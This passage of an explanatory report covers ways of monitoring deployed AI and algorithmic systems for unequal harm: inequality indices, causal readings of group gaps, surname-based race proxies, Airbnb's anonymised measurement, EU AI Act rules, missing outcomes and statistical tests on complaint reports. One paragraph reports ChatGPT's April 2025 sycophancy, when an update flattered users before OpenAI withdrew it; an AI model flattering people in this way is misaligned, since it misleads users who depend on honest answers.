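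### Measures that need no named groups

Every metric so far requires someone to choose the groups and to know who belongs to them. Economists measure inequality of income without knowing anything about people except what they earn, and their formulas work for anything that comes in amounts, such as hours of delay or views of a post. For n people with amounts x₁ to xₙ and a mean of m:

- Top 1% share = sum of the largest 1% of the amounts / sum of all the amounts
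- Gini coefficient = sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j / (2n²m)
- Atkinson index = 1 − [mean of xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / m, where ε ≥ 0 and ε ≠ 1

If 10 people out of 1,000 each wait 99 hours for a corrected decision and the other 990 each wait one hour, the worst-off 1 percent bear half the total waiting time. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for total concentration, is 0.49.

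The Atkinson index has the same range, but its user sets a parameter, ε, to choose how much weight to give people at the low end. If one member of a website visits once a week and another visits nine times, the index is 0.2 when ε is 0.5. This means a manager who chose that ε would consider four visits each just as good, even though the total is 20 percent lower.

These formulas suit benefits better than harms. The Atkinson index gives extra weight to the low end of a distribution, which for harm means the people who suffered least. Yes-or-no harms suit the formulas even less, because the Gini coefficient then equals one minus the share of people harmed. In the benefits example, it would rise from 0.950 to 0.953 if wrongful flags fell from 500 to 470, regardless of who received them. An organisation using these formulas for harm therefore needs to measure a harm that varies in degree, such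 as days without payment, and should track total harm alongside inequality.

Two companies have published accounts of using these measures on live products. In 2020, Saint-Jacques and colleagues at LinkedIn based the inequality analysis described earlier on the Atkinson index. They proposed setting the index's parameter ε by asking decision-makers how many of a million weekly sessions they would give up to reduce the share coming from the more active half of members from 95 to 70 percent. By the paper's formula, someone willing to go down to about 750,000 sessions has an ε of 0.5. If the index then rises by 0.01 in an A/B test, this person would rather lose 1 percent of sessions than launch the feature.

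One feature the researchers examined alerted job seekers within minutes of a suitable vacancy appearing. It reduced inequality in engagement, and poorly connected members gained more than well-connected ones. LinkedIn scrambled the published effect sizes for confidentiality, so only their directions are informative. The researchers also noticed that a test can give the wrong result about a feature's effect on inequality if it leaves out the least active members. A feature tested only on moderately and highly active people may narrow the gap between those two groups while leaving the least active further behind, so LinkedIn also estimated the effect on its whole membership.

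In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (2022), Lazovich, Belli and colleagues at Twitter studied more than 100 million people who had posted on the platform in August 2021. For every type of engagement, from views to reposts with comments, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 and the top 1 percent of authors received more than 70 percent of the total. The researchers rated the top-share measure best overall, partly because non-experts can understand it. It also distinguished between recommendation sources, showing that attention was distributed more unequally for posts from accounts a reader didn't follow than for posts from accounts they did, especially among authors with few followers.

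Twitter became X in 2023, but outside researchers have continued to use these measures. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* found a Gini coefficient of 0.72 for how much participants' friends posted and 0.83 for how often participants saw those friends' posts. This suggests that the recommender added to an existing inequality, though the ranges around both figures are wide. In medicine, *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) applied seven inequality measures to 18 models that outline brain tumours on scans. The more accurate models tended to perform more evenly across patients, but not reliably enough to use accuracy as a measure of equity.

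Inequality between groups can change while inequality between individuals stays the same. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, give an example with six people in two groups. When a person in one group swaps amounts with a person in the other, the Gini coefficient stays at 0.25, but the gap between the groups disappears. They also compared the two kinds of inequality using daily likes and reposts in 2021 for about 175,000 US authors whose voter records they could match. Days with a higher Gini coefficient or top 1 percent share also tended to have larger average differences by gender, race and age, with correlations of up to 0.61, and up to 0.78 for combinations such as age and gender. The correlations were weaker for the difference between the best-off and worst-off groups.

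That last result limits how useful these measures are for monitoring, because a monitor usually needs to find the worst-off group. They are useful as an alarm when an organisation has no data on groups, or when the people losing out share something nobody thought to record, such as a slow internet connection. Lazovich and colleagues present them as a supplement to group comparisons. LinkedIn had added group comparisons by 2022, when *Representation-Aware Experimentation* described a platform called Every Member, which measures how far the averages of named groups are from equal and sends alerts about experiments with extreme effects.

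### When a gap is not the model's fault

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (June 2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues argued that the presence or absence of a gap in metrics between groups does not reliably show whether a model is fair, although group metrics are usually read that way.

Even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups, because the groups themselves differ. Suppose the calibrated score in the earlier table already uses everything anyone can know about the applicants. More data or better engineering then couldn't change its false positive rates, which are 20 percent in one group and 6 percent in the other. The tumour models may be a real example. Ruffle and colleagues found that differences between patients explained more of the variation in performance than differences between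 models. The models performed markedly worse for patients who had only had a biopsy than for those whose tumours had been fully removed, and sex had little effect. A performance gap between two hospitals could therefore reflect the operations they perform.

Equal performance can also hide a problem. If the best achievable accuracy is 85 percent for group A and 95 percent for group B, a model that reaches 85 percent for both has no gap but is 10 points less accurate for B than it could be. Errors in the data can hide problems too. Suppose 20 in every 100 people in each group have a disease, but doctors diagnose all of the cases in group A and only half in group B. A model that predicts a risk of 20 percent for A and 10 percent for B matches the records perfectly but understates B's risk by half, and no comparison within those records can reveal the error.

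Pfohl and colleagues propose that analysts first draw a causal diagram of how they think the groups differ. The analysts might assume that one group is older, but that people of the same age and health have the same risk in either group. They might instead assume that people with the same characteristics have different risks depending on their group, because something unmeasured differs. Or they might assume that a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it. From each assumption, they can predict which gaps a good model would show and which variable should account for them.

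To test whether that variable accounts for the gap, the analyst reweights the whole population to match the subgroup on the variable, recomputes the metric, and subtracts the result from the subgroup's actual figure. Suppose a model's error rate is 5 percent for people under 60 and 15 percent for older people, who make up a fifth of the population. The overall rate is then 7 percent. Group B's rate is 11 percent, but 60 percent of its members are older. Reweighted to that age mix, the population's error rate is also 11 percent, so age explains the whole gap. If group B's rate were 14 percent, three points would remain unexplained. If the variable is the risk score itself, the test shows whether a given score means the same thing in each group.

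A related check is to give the model each person's group and see whether its predictions improve. If they do, the same characteristics imply different risks in different groups. Pfohl and colleagues tried these methods on simulated data and US census data. Adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of who has public health insurance for nearly every group, and the other characteristics generally did not explain the gaps between groups. Adding race and ethnicity improved income predictions less, and the other characteristics explained more of the gaps.

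The method has a serious weakness, which the paper acknowledges. A very poor model can pass the test if it ignores group membership. If the model is equally bad for all older people, age will "explain" why a group with many older people fares badly. The tests also assume that the data represent the population and that accurate prediction serves fairness.

Deciding what to control for is also difficult. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked language models from three companies to pick 10 posts at a time from sets of 100, without identifying who wrote them. Authors aged 65 and over were over-represented by 3.5 percentage points, and those aged 25 to 34 were under-represented by 2.7. The models favored posts about news and social concerns, which made up 49 percent of the oldest group's posts and 15 percent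 of those by 18- to 24-year-olds. Adjusting for topic, length and style reduced the typical association between an author's demographics and selection by about a third. This adjustment doesn't remove the harm, because the models' topic preferences are part of what the system does, and younger authors lose the same visibility whether or not the gap is explained. Controlling for a patient's age is reasonable when age makes the prediction harder, but controlling for a preference built into the system can lead an analyst to excuse the harm that monitoring is meant to find.

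### What group metrics are good for, and a minimum set

Pfohl and colleagues recommend using their tests alongside ordinary group metrics, which remain the most direct way to find out who is being harmed. A wrongful investigation is just as unpleasant when age differences explain the gap between groups. Group metrics can also show that a gap has changed. If it holds steady at four points for a year and then jumps to nine, something has happened, even if nobody worked out how much of the original four points the model caused. Group metrics alone cannot identify a cause or prove that a system is fair.

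The table below proposes a minimum set of metrics for four kinds of system. Each metric should be computed for every subgroup large enough to measure, and the worst group's figure should be reported next to the gap between groups. Open-ended conversation needs different metrics because a chatbot's answer is seldom simply right or wrong.

| System | Main harm | Minimum metrics | What they can miss |
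|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Rejection of qualified applicants | Selection rate at each stage; false negative rate on a sample that people have assessed independently | Bias in the assessment; people put off from applying |
| Credit | Refusal of people who would repay; loans to people who cannot | Approval rate; calibration of the default score; both error rates where outcomes are known | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
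| Medical risk | Missed illness; unnecessary treatment | Calibration; false negative and false positive rates at the cut-off in use; harm weighted by severity | Illness that nobody diagnosed |
| Content ranking | Loss of visibility | Each group's share of recommended posts minus its share of eligible posts; top 1% share of views | Harm to readers and to people whom the posts are about |

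## Missing group data and missing outcomes

Every metric in the table above requires knowing which group a person belongs to, and many also require knowing what the right decision would have been. Organisations often know neither. A car lender in the United States generally may not ask applicants their race, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Asking people and linking records

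The simplest way to learn someone's group is to ask, but the law often restricts this. US lenders generally may not ask about race, with mortgages as the main exception. In the EU, data protection law by default prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Consent can lift the ban, but *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that employers can seldom rely on it, because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them.

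People who choose to state their group may also differ from those who don't. Suppose an employer rejects half of the applicants in group B, and 40 percent of the successful applicants but only 20 percent of the rejected ones state their group. The rejection rate among those who state it is 33 percent instead of 50 percent, so group B appears to do much better than it does.

*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that delays in recording patients' race distorted estimates of health disparities. Inferring the missing entries from names and addresses did not fully solve the problem, and often led to overestimates of how common a condition was in minority groups.

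An analyst can sometimes find missing group data in another record. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) links car insurance premiums to North Carolina's voter file, where voters state their own race. An analyst who links records this way assumes that the matches are correct and that the people in both sources resemble those who aren't. A voter file leaves out people who cannot vote or haven't registered, and some of them may be the people a system treats worst.

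### Inferring race from a surname and an address

When race is unrecorded, US analysts commonly estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, explained its version in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). The method starts with a census list of 151,671 surnames, which gives the racial and ethnic make-up of the people who have each one. It then updates those shares using the make-up of the area where the person lives:

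P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)], summed over every group r′

Here r is the racial or ethnic group, s the surname and g the area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in that area.

The example below uses the surname Smith. According to the CFPB, 73 percent of people with that name are non-Hispanic white. The other figures are invented, and the example reduces the six census categories to three.

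| | White | Black | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all Smiths | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Adults in the area | 200 | 700 | 100 |
| Adults nationwide | 150 million | 30 million | 60 million |
| Area's share of the group, per million | 1.33 | 23.33 | 1.67 |
| Share of Smiths × area's share | 0.97 | 5.13 | 0.08 |
| BISG probability | 16% | 83% | 1% |

The probability that this Smith is Black is 22 percent based on the surname alone, 70 percent based on the area alone, and 83 percent based on both.

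The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and location are unrelated. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives with the same surname may live near each other, which breaks this assumption. Marriage causes another error. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) notes that when a woman takes her husband's surname, the name reflects his race. The bias should be largest in groups whose women most often marry men of another race and take their names, so comparisons between women of different races need special care.

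The CFPB excluded anyone whose surname was not on the list, which covers about 90 percent of the population. BISG is less reliable for Native American and multiracial people, so *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* reported no results for either group. A monitoring team that left these people out could not detect harm to them.

Most other countries have no table of surnames by race. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) instead uses lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, and combines them with data on where groups live. In tests on records that included people's actual group, including Lebanon's voter registry, the method estimated disparities about as precisely as standard BISG where both were possible. The lists alone would mislead, since "Lee" is on the list of Asian surnames but most Florida voters called Lee are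 white or Black.

### How a proxy can hide or exaggerate a gap

A cruder proxy uses only the group make-up of a neighbourhood. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans in each of two neighbourhoods, North and South. In North, 800 applicants belong to group B and 200 to group A, and in South the numbers are reversed. An analyst who knows only these totals could assign everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group, or could use weights, counting each applicant in North as 0.8 of a person in group B and 0.2 of a person in group A.

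| How the lender decides | True gap in approval rates | Gap by majority group | Gap by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 60% in North and 80% in South, regardless of group | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| Approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B in both places | 20 points | 12 points | 7 points |

Majority assignment exaggerates the gap when the lender looks only at location, and understates it when the lender treats groups differently within a neighbourhood. Weighting measures the gap exactly in the first case but understates it even more than majority assignment does in the second. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that weighting is accurate only if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy information. Direct discrimination violates that condition, so weighting can miss much of the harm an organisation most needs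 to find.

We cannot tell from the neighbourhood totals which kind of lender this is. Approval rates of 60 percent in North and 80 percent in South are compatible with any gap from 60 percentage points against group B to 20 points in its favour. Xin and colleagues cite a general proof that proxy data can usually show only the range a gap falls within.

Surnames help, but they don't remove the problem. Chasalow and colleagues consider two groups in one area and assume that surname has no further bearing on the outcome once race is known. They prove that assigning each person to the likelier group then shrinks the gap:

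measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the shares of people in each assigned group who belong to the other group. If these are 10 and 20 percent, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. The BIRDiE correction method uses the same assumption to recover the true gap from differences between surnames, but *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* predicts that the error from married names will persist.

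In real data, BISG has both understated and overstated disparities. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied about 12,000 applicants for small business loans. Approval rates for Black and other applicants differed by 1.3 percentage points when the researchers inferred race with BISG, but by 2.3 points when they classified photographs with software and checked the results by hand. The photographs were an imperfect benchmark, but better than BISG. In a separate set of loans where borrowers had stated their race, the correlation with borrowers stating that they were Black was 0.87 for photographs and 0.52 for BISG. In mortgage lending, by contrast, two studies that Xin and colleagues review found that BISG exaggerated disparities.

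A biased proxy can still reveal change if its errors stay the same. With the error rates above, a gap that doubles from 5 to 10 points would appear to double from 3.5 to 7. But if people move into or out of a neighbourhood, the errors change too, and the measured gap can change even if the system treats everyone as it did before. Lenders can also adapt to the measure. Greenwald and colleagues argue that a lender whose regulator relies on BISG has an incentive to approve people the formula rates as probably Black, whether or not they are.

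### Measuring groups without exposing individuals

Airbnb, the home rental company, measures gaps in the United States without storing a list of its users' races. Its Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020, compares how often guests succeed in booking. Hosts who discriminate act on the race they perceive, so the project records perceived race instead of asking guests. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe the procedure:

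1. Airbnb prepares a table showing how many of each guest's requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. It blurs the numbers until every row is identical to at least k − 1 others, a property called k-anonymity. With k = 2, a guest with one acceptance and one rejection and another with one acceptance and two rejections both become "1 acceptance, 1.5 rejections". Airbnb deletes rows that are too unusual to match.
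3. It replaces each guest's account number with a random one and sends an outside partner that number, the guest's first name and the profile photo. Encryption prevents Airbnb from reopening the file.
4. People at the partner record the race they perceive and return it with the random number.
5. Airbnb joins the two files. If everyone in a set of identical rows has the same recorded race, it changes one at random, because otherwise anyone who knew that a guest was in the set would know that guest's recorded race. It then removes the random numbers, and it deletes the finished table after 30 days.

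Airbnb considered BISG but found it too inaccurate for this purpose. In simulations of its own method with k set at 5 or 10, the smallest effect that an experiment could reliably detect grew by up to 20 percent, which Airbnb can offset with a larger sample. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company now checks how much blurring changes the data, by comparing each column before and after. In the paper's small example, the correlation between the original and blurred values is 1.00 for acceptances but 0.58 for rejections.

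In 2021, Airbnb guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4 percent of bookings and guests perceived as white in 94.1 percent. Fortune (2022) reported that these figures came from a random sample of 750,000 requests. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) put the 2023 rates at 94.8 and 96.2 percent, so the gap had fallen from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The improvement is smaller when measured as a ratio of failed bookings, since guests perceived as Black failed 1.46 times as often as those perceived as white in 2021 and 1.37 times as often in 2023. Airbnb credits several product changes, including wider access to bookings that don't need host approval, but the update does not separate their effects from other causes.

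Lighthouse still requires an outside firm to see names and faces. In a method proposed by He and colleagues for recruitment platforms, no organisation keeps a readable record of anyone's group. The method uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can read.

After hearing whether they got the job, candidates may tell an independent third party which group they belong to. The third party turns the answer into a number, say 2, and adds a random number, say 57. It sends the employer 59, keeps −57 and deletes the original answer. Neither number alone reveals the answer, but they add up to 2. The two organisations' computers then combine the numbers in encrypted form and release only group results, such as the share of women who reached an interview. The employer receives a number even for candidates who declined to answer, so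 it cannot tell who took part.

The team tested the calculation at InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment platform, on 1.78 million applications from about 688,000 people. It took 46 minutes, which is fast enough for routine monitoring. But the trial used age and gender, which candidates had already given the platform, and InfoJobs acted as the third party itself. The trial therefore does not show how many candidates would disclose their ethnicity, or whether an outside body would run such a service. The method also assumes that the employer and the third party don't collude, and it cannot stop the results from revealing information about individuals. If only one person in a group applied, that group's interview rate reveals whether that person got an interview.

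### What EU law allows

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to let more organisations process sensitive data in order to detect and correct bias. Before that, the Act's exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring software. The new Article 4a, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and both providers and deployers of other AI systems. For these newly included organisations, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The processing must always be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

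- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
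- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

It is less clear whether Article 4a covers monitoring after launch. For providers of high-risk systems, the permission refers to the Act's rules on data quality, which He and colleagues read as applying only to data for training, validation and testing. They read the proposed amendment the same way. The final wording for deployers doesn't repeat that reference and mentions outputs that influence a system's future inputs. A deployer can therefore argue that live monitoring is allowed, but relying on that argument carries some legal risk until a court or regulator confirms it.

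The conditions also affect how an organisation can monitor. The ban on access by other parties makes it hard to use an outside partner the way Airbnb does. Because of the deletion rule, an organisation that wants to follow a gap for years should plan to keep group totals and discard individual records. He and colleagues instead base their method on consent under data protection law. Article 4a permits bias detection but does not require it of these newly included organisations.

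### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Even with perfect group data, a lender sees repayment only for the loans it makes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, which arises when a system's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and repaid | 760 (95%) | 475 (95%) |
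| Refused, repayment unknown | 200 | 500 |

In both groups, 95 percent of this lender's borrowers repay. That doesn't show that the lender treats the groups alike, because the harm to look for is refusing people who would have repaid. If 400 of the 500 refused applicants in group B would have repaid, the lender turned away 46 percent of the applicants in that group who would have repaid a loan. Since the outcomes of refused applicants are unknown, this share could be anywhere from 0 to 51 percent for group B, and from 0 to 21 percent for group A.

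The lender could assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with similar records. This assumption is reasonable if the records contain everything that influenced the decision. If loan officers also relied on something they didn't write down, such as their impression at an interview, refused and approved applicants with similar records may differ in ways that aren't in the data.

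Hiring has a similar gap, because employers don't observe how rejected candidates would have performed. He et al. found that labelling by hand who was qualified for thousands of jobs wasn't feasible, so the platform had to rely on algorithmic matching scores. They warn that using these scores can build bias into the definition of "qualified", much as investigators' judgements could bias the labels in Amsterdam.

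Some outcomes do arrive, but too late, or later for some groups than for others. Suppose a screening tool misses 5 percent of cancers in both city and rural patients, but city patients get the correct diagnosis after three months and rural patients after nine. Six months after the scans, the records would show missed cancers only in the city. Comparing only cases that are at least a year old would solve this, but it would delay noticing a problem by at least a year.

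### Predictions that change the outcome

Staff who act on an AI system's warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a hospital system flags 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B, and 40 of the flagged patients in each group would deteriorate without treatment. Staff respond quickly to warnings about group A and prevent 30 of the 40 cases, but they respond slowly to warnings about group B and prevent only 10.

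The records now show that 10 flagged patients deteriorated in group A and 30 in group B. An analyst who treats deterioration as the outcome label would conclude that the system is three times as precise for group B, even though it predicted equally well for both groups and the hospital served group B worse. If developers retrained the system on these records, it could learn that patients in group A are at low risk and stop warning about them.

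Actions can also make a prediction come true. A lender that charges a supposedly risky borrower a higher interest rate makes default more likely.

The remedy starts with recording what people did after each prediction, and when. Staff response times by group would have revealed the problem in this hospital without any outcome labels. To judge the predictions themselves, the hospital could run the system for a period before launch without showing anyone the warnings. But patients or treatments may have changed since then, so the results may no longer hold. Withholding warnings at random after launch would give current evidence, but it would be hard to justify once staff know that the warnings save lives.

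### Estimating what the records leave out

Missing outcomes are a particular problem in medicine. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write that outcome labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. They cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They favour methods that need few labels. Each of these methods replaces the missing data with an assumption, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others.

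Random audits need the fewest assumptions. The lender in the table could approve 50 of the 500 refused applicants in group B at random. If 40 repaid, it could estimate that about 80 percent of all 500 would have, give or take 11 percentage points. The share of good borrowers it had turned away would then be between about 42 and 49 percent, compared with 0 to 51 percent without the audit. The estimate is reliable only if the choice is random and staff treat these borrowers like any others.

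The random audit in this case leaves the lender with ten bad loans, some of which may also hurt the borrowers. In other fields a random audit can be harder to defend. For the benefits-screening system discussed earlier, it would mean investigating people without any specific reason to suspect them, which is the harm the monitoring is supposed to limit. Reviewing documents already on file would be less intrusive, though it might miss some errors.

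When the evidence already exists and only a judgement is missing, an organisation can have experts label a sample of past cases. It can sample small groups more heavily if it corrects for this when calculating overall rates. Suppose reviewers check 90 of 9,000 cases in group A and find 3 errors, then check 100 of 1,000 cases in group B and find 20. Each reviewed case represents 100 cases in group A but only 10 in group B, so the estimate is 300 errors in group A and 200 in group B, or 5 percent of all cases. Pooling the samples without this weighting would give 12 percent.

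The same correction is necessary when software selects the cases with the least certain predictions, a technique called active learning, because errors are more common in those cases. Labelling also depends on the experts being equally accurate for every group. Hiding the system's decision from them makes them less likely to simply agree with it, but doesn't remove any biases they share with the people who produced the training data.

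Some methods estimate performance without new labels. If a system flags 200 people in one group with an average risk score of 80 percent, these methods estimate that about 40 of the flags are wrong. But if the scores are no longer calibrated for that group and only 60 percent of the flags are right, 80 are wrong and the estimate is still 40. The methods assume that the scores are still calibrated for each group, which is often what is in doubt.

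Another approach is to test the incoming data for drift. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that using such a test to judge performance assumes a stable relation between data and outcomes, which an organisation usually cannot verify without labels. Comparing incoming data with launch data also cannot detect a gap that already existed at launch. These methods are useful for deciding where to spend an audit budget, but a reassuring result is weak evidence that all groups are doing well.

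An early proxy is a quick sign of a slow outcome, such as a missed first payment as a sign of default. It must predict the outcome equally well in every group. Suppose half of the borrowers in group A who miss the first payment later default, but only a fifth of those in group B do, because many of them get paid later in the month. The proxy would then exaggerate group B's losses. A lender can check the proxy separately for each group, using older loans whose outcomes it knows, and repeat the check as new loans mature.

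A random audit can supply both the missing outcomes and the missing group data if the organisation may lawfully ask the people in it which group they belong to. The organisation can then use the sample to measure how often a proxy such as BISG is wrong and whether those errors hide or exaggerate the gap between groups. Even a sample of a few hundred people could show whether the proxy's figures for everyone else can be trusted at all, as long as most of those asked answer.

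## Complaints, appeals and incident reports as evidence

Complaints can reveal mistakes that nobody had thought of, while a random audit can estimate how often a system makes a mistake that someone has already defined. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, offered people a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted seeing. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that YouTube's own recommendations produced a disproportionate share of these videos and that non-English speakers were worst affected. Average viewing time would not have revealed either problem.

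The response to a complaint depends largely on who hears it. In April 2025, users' examples of ChatGPT's sycophancy were funny or alarming enough to spread on X, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update that caused it. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that they linked to ChatGPT, some of which had been going on for weeks. OpenAI announced no comparable fix. That problem was harder to solve than one that could be rolled back, but Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that it also mattered that Reddit presents such cases as individual stories. A fault that affects a small group and doesn't make an interesting post may never get the attention that the sycophancy did.

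### Why raw counts mislead

After the update in the earlier benefits example, the system wrongly flagged 270 of 9,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose 40 percent of the wrongly flagged people in group A complain, but only 10 percent of those in group B do, perhaps because they have less time or trust the office less. The office receives 108 complaints from group A and 20 from group B. A manager who looked only at these totals would investigate the treatment of group A, although people in group B were almost seven times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

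*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three factors that are combined in a count of incidents: how many people or cases were exposed to the system, how often exposure led to harm, and how readily people report harm. Dividing each group's count by the group's size corrects for the first. In the example, 1.2 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B complained, so group B now looks worse off, but the gap still appears much smaller than it really is because the two groups differ in how readily they report harm.

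### From a share of reports to a relative risk

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. For each subgroup, the test checks whether the group's share of the reports, divided by its share of the population the system serves, exceeds a chosen factor, β.

Let R mean that a person files a report, Y that the person was harmed, and G that the person belongs to the group. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the group's reporting rate divided by everyone's:

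P(G | R) / P(G) = P(R | G) / P(R)

A reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harm, which the paper writes as ρ. This number includes mistaken reports. So

ratio = [P(Y | G) / P(Y)] × [ρ(G) / ρ]

The first bracket is the relative risk, which is the group's rate of harm divided by the population's. The second shows how readily the group reports compared with the population. If the ratio is at least β, and the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the population does, then

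relative risk ≥ β / b

Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of applicants and 35 percent of complainants, a ratio of 1.75. If the group over-reports by a factor of at most 1.25, its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, meaning its members suffer the harm at least 40 percent more often than the average applicant.

In the benefits example, group B makes up 10 percent of cases and 15.6 percent of complainants, a ratio of 1.56. Its relative risk of being wrongly flagged is actually 4.26, but it files only 37 percent as many complaints per wrongful flag as the population does. If only 5 percent of its wrongly flagged members had complained, the ratio would have been 0.85 and no test would have raised an alarm. The lack of an alarm is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe, even though an alarm can be good evidence of harm.

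Reports arrive one at a time, so Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which stay valid when someone checks them after every report. The version that they favour works like a series of bets. Each group starts with a score of 1, and every new report changes it:

new score = old score × [1 + λ × (x − β × population share)]

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it using earlier reports. For example, if a group makes up 10 percent of the population, β is 2 and λ is fixed at 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the group's score by 1.4, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group files 20 percent of reports, these changes cancel out on average. If it files 35 percent, the score typically grows by about 5 percent per report.

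The test flags a group when the group's score reaches the number of groups divided by the permitted error rate. With 29 groups and an error rate of 10 percent, the threshold is 290, and the group in this example would reach it after roughly 115 reports. The error rate is the permitted chance of ever flagging any group whose true share of reports does not exceed β times its population share. Whether a flag means that the group has suffered more harm still depends on how people report.

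### Two trials on real data

Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, among young men. Dai and colleagues asked how soon their test would have revealed this. They took the myocarditis reports in the US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, in the order in which they arrived in 2021, and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex at a 10 percent error level. The betting-style test gave these results:

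| Factor β | Men aged 18 to 29 flagged after | Males aged 12 to 17 flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (March 23) | 241 reports (May 8) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (March 28) | 259 reports (May 11) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (April 5) | 302 reports (May 15) |

The choice of 2 is based on a second formula, which gives the minimum share of a group that was harmed. Let t and f be the rates at which harmed and unharmed members report, each divided by the whole population's average reporting rate. If t is greater than f, the share harmed is at least (β − f) / (t − f). The researchers assumed that f was at most 2 in every group, so mistaken reports alone could not push a group's ratio, β, above 2.

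When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles, so the early alarm was not just due to a lucky ordering. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. In early 2021, someone would first have had to pick it out of all the reported symptoms, perhaps prompted by doctors' published case studies.

The second trial used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three of the largest US lenders. It counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and it covered 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. No reporting system existed, so the researchers simulated one in three ways. In the first version, refused applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, refused applicants with the weakest finances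 were the most likely to report, so many reports did not involve the harm. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting-style test flagged a group, with that group's average true relative risk in brackets.

| Who reports | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 (1.70) | 16,425 (1.98) |
| Every refused applicant | 519 (1.65) | 9,977 (1.89) |
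| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 (1.65) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The flagged groups suffered more of these refusals than average, even when reporting was least helpful. With a higher β, the test flagged worse-affected groups but needed many more reports. In one of the 100 trials behind the 16,425 figure, it had not stopped after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore advise starting with a low β and raising it, which is statistically valid with this method. An approximate test, reliable only with large numbers of reports, stopped sooner, after an average of 271 in one setting, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

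These results are better than the formula guarantees. In the three simulations, the most over-reporting group filed 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the population. With a β of 1.8, the guaranteed minimum relative risk is 1.29 in the first simulation and below 1 in the other two, where the formula therefore doesn't guarantee any elevated risk. The test found groups with a real disadvantage in this dataset, but it might not in another. The measure of harm also has the same weakness as Amsterdam's metric for Smart Check, because it divides by all applicants in the group, not just those with healthy debt ratios.

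### When the assumptions fail

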